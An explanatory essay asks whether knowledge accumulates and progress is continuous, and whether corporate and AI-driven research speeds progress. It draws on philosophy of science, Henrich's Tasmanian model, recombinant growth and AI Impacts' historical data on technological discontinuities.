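# Whether progress is cumulative and continuous, and how the shift from individual discoverers to corporate research affects its pace

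## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Philosophers of science, historians and economists disagree about how steadily knowledge has grown and what sets its pace. This disagreement matters for forecasting, because people often estimate when a future technology will arrive by extending a past trend, and the estimate is only as good as the account of progress behind the trend.

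According to one argument, such estimates are too late. On this view, knowledge is a "cumulative continuum", a steady build-up to which individuals and small groups contributed most of the important pieces. Large companies now employ thousands of people to do what inventors once did alone or with a few assistants, so knowledge should build up faster. Transformative technology, meaning technology that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, should therefore arrive sooner than the past record suggests.

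Here is the argument in steps, with the kind of evidence that bears on each.

1. Knowledge is cumulative. The evidence comes from the history and philosophy of science, above all from cases where scientists abandoned a theory or craftsmen forgot a technique.
2. Progress is continuous enough to project. Testing this takes long series of measurements on a single scale, such as the density of computer chips.
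3. Individuals and small groups made most of the important discoveries. Here one needs historical records of who did what, and also of who else was close to doing it.
4. Large companies now organise research at scale. Data on staff, spending and patents make this the easiest claim to check.
5. Therefore the projected dates are too late. No historical record settles this directly; it takes an estimate, from growth economics, of how much extra progress extra research buys.

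The argument's main weakness is that its conclusion doesn't follow from its four premises. None of them establishes how much a large organisation adds to the rate of progress.

### Effort and productivity

Research effort is what goes into research, counted as researchers, money, computing power or some combination. Research productivity is the rate of progress per unit of that effort. In many economic models, long-run growth is the product of the two, as *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) points out. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. By the paper's count, the same doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Because productivity fell as effort rose, a reader who looked only at effort would have expected much faster progress in chips than actually occurred.

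Effort need not mean people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, counts three inputs: human labour ($L$), computing power for experiments ($E$) and computing power for running AI models that do some of the work ($K$). The growth rate of effort is then an average of the three growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending:

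$$g_R = S_L\,g_L + S_E\,g_E + S_K\,g_K$$

Suppose a company spends half its research budget on staff and half on the two kinds of computing. If its staff grows 10% a year and both kinds of computing grow 50%, its research effort grows 30% a year, three times as fast as its headcount.

### A staircase and a library

The phrase "cumulative continuum" combines two separate properties. Knowledge is cumulative when later results build on earlier ones and little is lost. Progress is continuous when some measure of it follows its earlier trend without sudden large jumps. Progress can be cumulative without being continuous. For example, a child learning to swim may practise floating, kicking and breathing for weeks while the distance they can swim without help stays at zero, then swim a whole length of the pool one afternoon. The child kept the skills learned along the way, but nobody could have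 predicted when the jump would come from a record of the earlier distances.

Progress can also be continuous without being cumulative. If a town library buys 3,000 books a year and throws out 2,000, its collection grows steadily by 1,000 a year, even though some of the discarded books are the last local copies.

Evidence that progress is cumulative is not evidence that it is continuous, and the argument relies on the two claims for different reasons. Continuity justifies a forecaster in extending the past trend. Accumulation is supposed to explain why the trend keeps rising, but it can equally explain why it flattens. *It seems hard to avoid scientific stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls science "an essentially cumulative enterprise" and argues that stagnation seems hard to avoid because of the burden of knowledge, meaning that the more earlier researchers have found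 out, the more a newcomer has to learn before adding anything.

Continuous progress can also be either linear or accelerating. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects technical change to accelerate until "human life will be irreversibly transformed", as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet sees roughly linear progress in his own field and in every other field he knows a little about. These two views imply very different dates for future advances.

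Part of that disagreement is about what to measure. Chollet complains that people who see exponential progress rely on figures such as patents per year, which he thinks track how many people work in a field and are a poor measure of how fast it advances. *How AI could slow scientific progress* similarly distinguishes the production of research, which can be counted, from progress, which has no clear and objective metric. This makes it harder to show that companies sped up progress, because we would expect a company's staff and patents to grow when it hires, whether or not progress speeds up.

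### The end of genius?

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, who has studied scientific genius for more than three decades, argues that individuals once drove science but no longer do. In *Scientific genius is extinct*, a short piece in *Nature*, Simonton (2013) first defines a creative scientist as someone whose ideas are original and useful. A genius has ideas that are also surprising, meaning that they create a new expertise instead of extending an old one. Galileo did this by founding telescopic astronomy, and Darwin by overturning the biology of his day.

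Simonton thinks both routes have closed. For more than a century, he writes, every new discipline has been a hybrid of existing ones, like biochemistry or astrophysics. He follows the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in holding that a revolution needs a discipline in crisis, with findings piling up that it can't explain. Outside theoretical physics, he sees little more than loose ends. Much of the best work now comes from large, well-funded teams. He adds that science will not stop and that today's scientists are no less intelligent than their predecessors. People can still propose revolutionary ideas, but other scientists are less likely to take them up.

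In *Is Scientific Genius Obsolete?* (2016), the longer version of the piece, his example of that last point is Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, which in 2002 purported to launch a revolution that never came. One failed book is thin evidence, since plenty of would-be revolutions presumably failed in Darwin's century as well. Simonton also finds it difficult to imagine that scientists have overlooked a phenomenon worthy of its own discipline. The problem with this reasoning is that his own definition of genius includes surprise, so a discovery that people could easily imagine beforehand would not qualify. To his credit, he describes what would refute him, such as a physicist whose theory unifies the four fundamental forces, yields surprising predictions that experiments can test, needs few assumptions and forces a rewrite of the introductory textbooks.

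The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar replied within the week on *Scientific American*'s blog network, in *Is the age of scientific genius over?* (2013). He accepts that nobody may found another basic discipline in the next few decades, but not that revolutions have to happen at the most fundamental level. Neuroscientists know the components of the brain and have a fair idea of how they connect, yet no theory links the single neuron to the larger modules and to the outside world. Such a theory would be a revolution even if it revealed nothing deeper than neurons.

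Jogalekar separates experiment from theory. No individual can build a Large Hadron Collider, but one brilliant theorist could still piece together everything a huge collaboration has found. He also thinks "collective genius" is doing well, and cites FoldIt, a project in which many people work together on hard scientific problems.

Neither of them says much about the speed of progress, which the argument about dates depends on. Simonton believes that science will go on getting "faster, higher, stronger", but he gives no measurement, and the team science he describes consists largely of refinement. His view suggests a later date if transformative technology depends on surprising discoveries, but it is no obstacle if a great deal of careful extension of existing knowledge is enough. He was writing about the natural sciences and leaves open which of these transformative technology requires.

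### Companies that could enter any industry

Simonton discusses large teams, while the AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses on technology companies. In *Tech company singularities*, Critch (2022) defines a "fully general tech company" as one that could become a world leader in essentially any industry within about a year of its board and chief executive deciding to. A "tech company singularity" is a company's transition to that state. The definition compares a company's abilities with those of other companies, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by comparing an AI system's abilities with a human's. Critch thinks AGI could cause the transition, but that there is some chance a company will make it before AGI is developed. In July 2021 he predicted a tech company singularity between 2030 and 2035, and in April 2022 he changed this to 2027–2033. The post gives no calculation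 for either prediction.

In the comments on Critch's post, readers questioned his definition. One asked whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would qualify if it spent nearly everything it had on buying coal companies. Critch explained what counts as a company's choice but didn't address the purchases. That omission matters here because buying a mine adds nothing to knowledge. Another reader doubted that a technology company would ever lead in mining. A rival that sold AI-based research services to existing miners would probably do better, at least within a year, because part of miners' expertise is negotiating permits with governments, which software doesn't speed up much.

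I think the second objection is more damaging to a forecast because, if it holds, technology companies can take a growing share of the economy while the industries they sell to still move at their old pace.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, which bears more directly on discovery, borrows three categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: speed, collective and quality superintelligence. It places corporations closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves that term for groups far more powerful than any that exist. Whether many competent people can ever match one Darwin is a separate question, and the argument's premises conflict on it.

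### Premises that conflict

If progress has depended on rare individuals, so that without Einstein physicists would have waited a very long time for relativity, then a company could hire ten thousand good researchers without hiring one of those individuals.

If the discoveries were bound to come anyway, individuals never set the pace, and replacing them with companies changes little unless the companies also put in more effort overall. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876, and at least three other tinkerers had built working models years before, according to Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*. On this view, Bell hardly affected when the telephone arrived.

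For the argument to work, individuals must have brought discoveries forward by some years, through a quality that companies can now supply in bulk. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to saying this. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

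The talent would come from millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. On that basis, Amodei predicts that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years.

This argument is coherent, but it is a weak argument for companies as they have been until now. Amodei also observes that successful projects were often scrappy afterthoughts without massive funding, which counts against ordinary big organisations, so the argument depends entirely on the AI. Even with AI, he expects limits, including the time experiments on living things take and the lack of good data.

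Individuals may also have done less than people suppose. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013), an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people habitually credit single geniuses with the work of groups. For example, some people believe that Einstein invented the atom bomb, a project that took more than 100,000 people. If groups already did much of the work, the shift from individuals to companies is smaller than it looks, and one can expect less acceleration from it.

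Continuity also poses a problem for the argument, because corporate laboratories have existed for over a century and a trend from that period already includes their contribution. Suppose a technology improved tenfold every decade while the number of researchers doubled every decade. Anyone who extends that trend by another decade implicitly assumes that the number of researchers will double again. Progress will beat the projected date only if research effort grows faster than before or each unit of effort achieves more than the trend implies.

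Extra effort also has to produce extra progress. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the LessWrong essay quotes at length, thinks that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. He says their number has risen enormously while the rate of real progress has stayed about the same. This may be because problems keep getting harder, in which case the added scientists prevented a slowdown and more of them would help, or because each discovery has to wait for the one before it, in which case more of them would do very little. The essay leans towards the first explanation. The statistics don't settle the question, at least for the American economy as a whole. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) finds no particular support in the raw data for the idea that a growing number of researchers was an important driver of US productivity growth.

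The most developed recent argument for this conclusion relies on research effort growing much faster than it has before. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that global research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They argue that once the AI total begins to rival the human one, overall research effort will grow faster than ever, probably enough to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect large gains in mathematics and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Their argument depends on whether AI can substitute for human researchers and on how much progress the additional labour produces, and it needs no premise about individual discoverers.

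## Does knowledge accumulate, or is some of it lost and replaced?

Until the middle of the twentieth century, most people who wrote about science assumed that knowledge is cumulative. In 1936 the historian George Sarton wrote that gathering and ordering knowledge are the only human activities that are "truly cumulative and progressive". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), philosophers effectively challenged this view in the 1960s and 1970s. They pointed out that scientists also discard ideas, including theories that had worked well for a long time.

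### Phlogiston and oxygen

A chemist in 1750 would probably have explained a fire by saying that the burning material gives off a substance called phlogiston. In this theory, metals also contained phlogiston and lost it when strong heat turned them to powder. By about 1800, most chemists had accepted Antoine Lavoisier's explanation that burning material takes up oxygen from the air. Whether they had added to their knowledge or replaced one set of beliefs with another depends on what counts as progress.

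Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, defends the older view that scientific progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. On his account, a belief must be true and justified to count, so a lucky guess adds nothing. Even small additions count, according to a PhilEvents announcement of one of his lectures, *Scientific progress as the accumulation of scientific knowledge* (2022). For example, physicists made progress when they learned that X-rays exist, even before they understood them.

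On this view, chemists lost no knowledge when they gave up phlogiston, because the claim that burning metals release it was false and so had never been knowledge. They still knew that heating certain ores with charcoal produces metal.

Bird's definition partly guarantees that knowledge accumulates, because a theory that turns out to be false was never knowledge, so dropping it can't be a loss. The definition can't help a forecaster estimate how much of what scientists rely on today will still be accepted in fifty years, since nobody can yet tell which parts are knowledge.

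Bird also has to account for theories that are false but very good, like Newton's mechanics. He answers that the claim that Newton's mechanics is approximately right is true, so people can know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two problems with this. First, scientists usually state their theories exactly, without knowing how large a margin of error would make them true, and Newton could hardly have worked out the margin without Einstein's theory. Second, some theories, such as Ptolemy's Earth-centred system and the phlogiston theory, are too wrong to be even approximately right. *What is theoretical progress of science?* (Saatsi 2019) concludes that a new theory can correspond better to unobservable reality without adding to anyone's knowledge.

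Karl Popper thought that scientists replace false theories with other false theories that are closer to the truth. That fits the chemists fairly well, because Lavoisier was wrong about several things but closer to the truth about burning than earlier chemists were. "Closer" is difficult to define. Popper proposed that the better theory should have more true consequences and fewer false ones, keeping all the old truths and adding no new falsehoods.

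When one false theory replaces another, the new theory can't gain a true consequence without also gaining a false one. Suppose it gains a true consequence T that the old theory lacked. Because the new theory is false, it also has some false consequence F. It therefore implies "T and F", which is false and which the old theory didn't imply, because it didn't imply T. By a similar argument, the new theory can't lose a false consequence without also losing a true one.

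Later philosophers measured distance from the truth instead. Ilkka Niiniluoto, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, scores a theory by how close its best answer is to the truth, with a penalty for the wrong answers it leaves open. One of his examples challenges the view that progress is the accumulation of truths. Suppose an astronomer believes, wrongly, that there are either 9 or 20 planets. She then learns, correctly, that there are either 8 or 20. She concludes from the two that there are 20, which is much further from the right answer, 8, than her earlier belief was.

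### What the chemists gave up

Thomas Kuhn described scientific progress without appealing to truth. He thought scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they all accept, and that their solutions accumulate. Occasionally a revolution replaces the framework. Most of the old framework's ability to solve problems carries over to the new one, but some is lost, which philosophers call Kuhn loss.

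Phlogiston theory is a well-known example of a lost explanation. Older chemists explained why metals are all shiny and easy to shape by saying that they all contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's followers had no replacement for that explanation, and scientists found a good one only in the twentieth century, when physicists worked out how electrons behave inside metals. The old explanation was wrong, so Bird would say that nobody lost any knowledge. But for more than a hundred years chemists had no good answer to a question that their predecessors thought they had settled.

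Larry Laudan turned Kuhn's idea into a kind of score. A theory's score is the number of empirical problems it solves, weighted by importance, minus its conceptual problems and its anomalies, which are problems that a rival solves and it doesn't. Suppose all problems are weighted equally. If the phlogiston theory solves 10 problems and has 4 conceptual problems or anomalies, it scores 6. If the oxygen theory solves 12 and has 3, it scores 9. Moving to the oxygen theory is then progress, even though one of its anomalies is that it can't explain why metals are alike, which the phlogiston theory could.

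These numbers are invented, and it isn't clear that anyone could find real ones. The orbit of Mars could count as a single problem for Newton's mechanics, or as a separate problem for every moment at which one could ask where Mars is. Bird also objects that Laudan and Kuhn would have to count false solutions as progress. The fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and a collection of such "solutions" would count as progress as long as they followed from his theory.

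The philosopher Hasok Chang thinks progress is largely cumulative because scientists tend to keep useful theories from the past. He also argues that phlogiston had some successful uses and therefore has some reality, as oxygen does. One can accept that scientists keep useful theories without accepting that phlogiston is real. Engineers, for example, still calculate with Newton's mechanics because relativity gives almost the same answers at ordinary speeds.

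This disagreement matters less for forecasting technology than it might seem. Philosophers on all sides can agree that people in 1900 could predict and control chemical reactions far better than people in 1750. They differ on whether the theories accumulated. If they did not, that is a problem for anyone who expects future technology to come from steady additions to today's theories, but much less of a problem for someone extending a trend in what people can do.

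### How the Tasmanians lost their tools

Practical skills can also disappear without being refuted. Normally people learn a craft from others, keep most of the improvements and add a few of their own. This is called the ratchet effect, after a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) argues that this accumulation reversed in Tasmania.

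People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea covered the land bridge and cut them off. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing spears and sewn bark canoes.

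The Tasmanians may never have had some of these things, but they did have bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. They found no bone tools from after about 3,500 years ago. People had probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, which had also disappeared by the time Europeans came. The Tasmanians they met wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and spread grease or ochre on their bare skin.

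Henrich explains such losses with a model in which $N$ people each try to copy the most skilled person among them. Most of them do worse than the person they copy, typically by an amount $\alpha$. Their results also vary, by an amount $\beta$, so through luck or experiment a few of them do better. The next learners copy the best of these. From one round to the next, average skill changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

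where $\varepsilon$ is a constant, about 0.577. The first term is what people lose by copying badly. The second is what they gain because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. The skill improves only if

$$N > e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$$

A craft that is easy to copy, with $\alpha/\beta = 5$, needs only about 83 learners to avoid decline. One with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the craft with a ratio of 5 keeps improving, though more slowly, while the craft with a ratio of 8 goes from slow improvement to decline. This matches the Tasmanian pattern quite well, since bone tools disappeared while stone tools became smaller and finer.

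Henrich estimates that there were about 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. Leaving out children and assuming that men and women practised different crafts, he gets about 1,000 learners for a given skill. He doesn't rely on the exact figure.

Some archaeologists think that the Tasmanians gave up technologies for good reasons. One suggested that in their climate grease protected people better than clothes. Henrich replies by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south with similar food and cold winds. They sewed capes and moccasins, fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. This is a good answer to the climate argument, but it compares only a few societies, which differed in many ways besides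 population.

Fishing is a weaker example of lost knowledge than bone tools. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, perhaps because people lost the skill of fishing, but the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich asks why, in that case, seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether the Tasmanians ever fished.

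Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, makes a more basic criticism, that the model rests on rather strong assumptions about how skill is distributed and how carefully learners choose whom to copy. The predicted benefit of a larger population depends heavily on these assumptions. If people copied someone at random, $\ln N$ would drop out of the equation and a bigger population wouldn't help at all. If there were a ceiling on skill, extra learners would add less and less as the best of them approached it. Archaeologists still disagree about whether population size explains losses like this one.

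A safer lesson from Tasmania seems to be that a skill can decline without any catastrophe, even in a society that still needs it, if too few people learn it from each other. In Henrich's model, the rate of improvement depends on how many people can learn from one another, which may be far fewer than the total population. If one applied his equation to research, ten companies with 100 researchers each, all keeping their methods secret, would count as ten groups of 100. Letting them learn from each other would add $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, to the rate of improvement without any new hires. Research is very different from making stone tools, so the number deserves little weight, but it suggests that counting researchers can overstate what companies add.

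### Ten ideas make 45 pairs

The argument about dates holds only if old knowledge both survives and helps people find new things faster. One reason to expect it to help is that many inventions combine earlier ones. The economist Joseph Schumpeter put "new combinations" at the centre of economic development, and W. Brian Arthur later based a general account of technology on the idea that new devices are made from existing ones.

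The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. From $n$ ideas one can form $n(n-1)/2$ different pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 100 ideas give 4,950. Groups of three or more add further combinations. The economist Paul Romer observed that the ingredients of a child's chemistry set can form more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. This does not necessarily mean that progress speeds up dramatically as knowledge grows.

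Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, models economic growth as the result of combining existing ideas into new ones. He compares inventors to an agricultural research station that breeds better plants by crossing existing varieties. He argues that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to come up with new ideas than by their ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into something usable.

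Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a laboratory can test 500 pairs of ideas a year. With 10 ideas, it can test every pair in about five weeks. With 100 ideas it needs almost ten years, and with 1,000 ideas, which make 499,500 pairs, it needs almost a thousand. Long before that point, new ideas only add to the backlog, and the laboratory doesn't make useful discoveries any faster unless the new pairs are better than the old ones.

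If this is right, accumulation alone is a poor reason to expect acceleration, because there are already far more combinations than anyone can try. More researchers would help because they could try more of them. Weitzman's model therefore somewhat weakens the first premise of the argument and strengthens the fourth, that companies now organise research on a large scale.

Researchers choose which combinations to test first. A good chemist has a sense of which compounds are worth making, and better guesses would have the same effect as a bigger laboratory. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) adds a search for useful combinations to a standard growth model and examines what happens if AI systems predict much more accurately which combinations are valuable, in fields such as drug discovery and materials science. In the example above, a system that ruled out nine pairs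 in ten without discarding any useful ones would cut the thousand-year search to a hundred years. A system that often discarded useful pairs would also shorten the search, but the laboratory would miss some discoveries.

Caballero and Jaffe used the rate at which new patents cite older ones to estimate how much old ideas contribute to new ones. They found that this contribution declined over the twentieth century, so the stock of public knowledge was less useful to a new inventor than its size would suggest. They consider this quite consistent with the fall in what companies got out of their research over the same period.

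Citations are an imperfect measure, since inventors and patent offices can change how they cite, and citation counts don't show whether an inventor combined two old ideas or merely improved one. Still, the finding casts doubt on the assumption that a larger stock of knowledge automatically makes the next discovery easier, because inventors seem to have got less out of earlier patents even though anyone could still read them.

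### Keeping knowledge in use

Observations and measurements tend to last better than theories. A catalogue of stars remains useful whether astronomers think the Sun goes round the Earth or the Earth round the Sun. Kuhn and Popper would both have objected, rightly, that observations depend on theory, so no data are completely neutral. But the theory behind a measurement is often one that both sides of a dispute accept. Lavoisier and the believers in phlogiston disagreed about burning, but they could use the same balance and agree on how it worked.

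So the first premise holds up better for data, instruments and techniques than for theories. But techniques survive only if people keep practising and teaching them, as the Tasmanian case illustrates. Writing makes this much easier, and the Tasmanians had none. Even written knowledge, though, can depend on a small group of people who understand it.

In 1983 mathematicians announced that they had classified the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. According to *Science beyond individual understanding* (Nielsen, 2008), the proof had been under way since 1955 and filled about 500 journal articles by 100 mathematicians. Others later found many small gaps and at least one serious one, which took another 1,300 pages in two volumes to address.

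Nielsen contrasts this with Edwin Hubble's discovery in the 1920s that the universe is expanding. The discovery required an advanced telescope and a good deal of physics, but one dedicated person could master all of it. Nielsen expects even a simplified proof of the classification to be beyond any single person. He worries about reliability, since a result that nobody fully understands is hard to check.

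The same example raises a worry about preservation. Libraries can keep the 500 articles for centuries, but a future mathematician who doubted the theorem would need to find enough people who understood the separate parts of the proof. If the specialists retired without training successors, the theorem would still be in the textbooks, but mathematicians would have to take it on trust.

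## Does progress move smoothly or in jumps?

Even if no knowledge is ever lost, a projected date will be right only if the trend behind it holds. Suppose the range of electric aircraft grows by 20 km a year, and an airline needs another 400 km before it will buy any. At that rate, the airline will wait 20 years. If a new battery adds 300 km next year, the remaining 100 km will take five more years, and the total wait falls to six. If engineers run out of improvements, the airline may never buy any.

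Many technologies improve steadily. In more than 30 fields with good measurements, performance has grown by a roughly constant percentage a year, though that percentage varies a lot between fields. Actual progress deviates from this trend, and the deviations build up because each year's progress starts from where the previous year's ended. If performance typically ends a year 10% above or below the forecast, the typical error after 25 years is about five times as large, because the accumulated error grows with the square root of time. On a trend of 5% a year, the projected date for reaching a given level of performance would then be off by about ten years, even without a single large jump.

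### A straight line to infinity

The best-known projection of this sort is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) places in a tradition more than a century old. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argues that each technology builds on the ones before it and climbs more steeply, so the series adds up to exponential growth. He started with computer chips, then extended the law back through human tools, brains and the first living things to the Big Bang. Extending it forwards, he dates the "Singularity", when human and artificial intelligence merge, to the mid-2040s.

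The historian Henry Adams made a similar projection in the early twentieth century. He based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction and later applied it to human thought. He predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but this did not happen.

The forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. The two are hard to tell apart early on. An exponential quantity might go 1, 2, 4, 8, while a quantity on an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 goes 1, 2, 4, 7.5. Four steps later the first has reached 128 and the second only 56. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

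S-curves can mislead as well. In 2005 Modis fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people online to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. He offered the figure as a rough notion, but the example shows how hard it is to predict where growth will level off.

Another problem with Kurzweil's longest curve is that people chose its milestones after the fact. Someone listing the main events in her town's history might include its founding in the thirteenth century, a fire in the seventeenth, the railway in the nineteenth, and a hospital, a motorway, a university and a shopping centre, all since 1950. The gaps between events shrink towards the present, but perhaps only because she knows more about recent decades. To test whether change really sped up, she would need to set a rule for what counts as an event before looking at the dates, or use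 a long series of measurements on one scale.

### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, used measurements in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) to examine how often technologies have leapt ahead of their earlier trends. To compare leaps in areas as different as ship size and explosives, its researchers converted each one into years of progress at the earlier rate.

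The calculation, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes in full, begins with the value $\hat{y}$ that one would have expected on a given date from the last measurement and the earlier trend. The size of the jump is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to get from there to the actual value $y$. For a trend that adds $r$ units a year, this is

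$$J = \frac{y - \hat{y}}{r}$$

and for a trend that grows by a fraction $g$ a year, it is

$$J = \frac{\ln(y/\hat{y})}{\ln(1+g)}$$

On a trend of 2 units a year, a result 48 units above the expected value is a 24-year jump. On a trend of 5% a year, a result four times the expected value is a jump of $\ln 4/\ln 1.05$, or about 28 years. On a trend of 50% a year, the same fourfold result would be a jump of only 3.4 years. A modest invention in a slow-moving field can thus count for more years than a much larger advance in a fast-moving one.

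AI Impacts called a jump large if it equalled at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. The researchers also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend, because a surprising data point is weak evidence of a jump when the earlier data are sparse or noisy. They normally assumed that trends were linear or exponential.

The assumed shape of the earlier trend can greatly change how large a jump appears. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was roughly 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a particular date, in this case the late 1860s. On that curve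 the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Shipbuilders then apparently took another forty years to build a larger ship, so the hyperbola, although it fit the *Great Eastern* better, would have been useless for predicting the size of later ships.

### The ten largest jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward for good examples and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each case, the researchers then looked for a natural measure of progress and enough old data to establish a trend, which they often couldn't find.

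*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that each produced a large, robust jump. Katja Grace, who led the project, counts 37 trends at the start of her summary and 38 at the end. The project's main page also lists 38.

| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
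| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
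| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Nuclear weapons produced the largest jump in the table. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives from half that of the same weight of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which uses more detailed data, gives about 7,000 years. Measured against other plausible trends, the jump still equals more than 3,000 years of progress.

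The likely reason is physical. Grace (2015) points out in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear reactions typically involve about a hundred thousand times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, with a wide empty gap between the two. Gradual improvements to TNT could not have filled that gap.

Nuclear weapons sharply increased the explosive power one aeroplane could carry in 1945, but the cost figures show no similar jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, making one of the early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 per ton. With the factories and research included, the first nine bombs cost about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent. The comparison is rough, especially because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

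The transatlantic telegraph is similar. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures how fast a 140-character message could cross, and by that measure the first cable equaled 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. The cable took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words and failed within weeks. Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts also looked at how much information cables could carry across the Atlantic between 1956 and 2018, and found no jump of even ten years.

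Grace also suggests that the businessman Cyrus Field may have brought the cable forward by years. He led all five attempts, put in his own money and kept founding new companies after the failures. But his persistence hardly affected the size of the jump, because a telegraph would have been far faster than a ship whenever the cable was completed.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic looks like a jump for a different reason. It added sixteen years of fairly ordinary progress in aeroplanes to the record of transatlantic speeds in a single day. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but none could compete with ships until one could cover about 1,600 miles without landing. John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919 in a modified bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, its speed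 would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships.

A forecaster who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. But nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons from the slow improvement of chemical explosives.

Some of the trends without a large jump are surprising, though most belong to fields with less famous turning points. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the performance of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in the energy of particle accelerators. Penicillin didn't cause a jump of that size in the trend for US syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast.

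### How common are jumps?

Of the trends that AI Impacts examined, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. The share among all technologies is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends in which they or others suspected a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats 32% as a loose upper bound. That bound may not hold over a technology's whole history, because the researchers followed some trends for only a limited period and may have missed earlier or later jumps.

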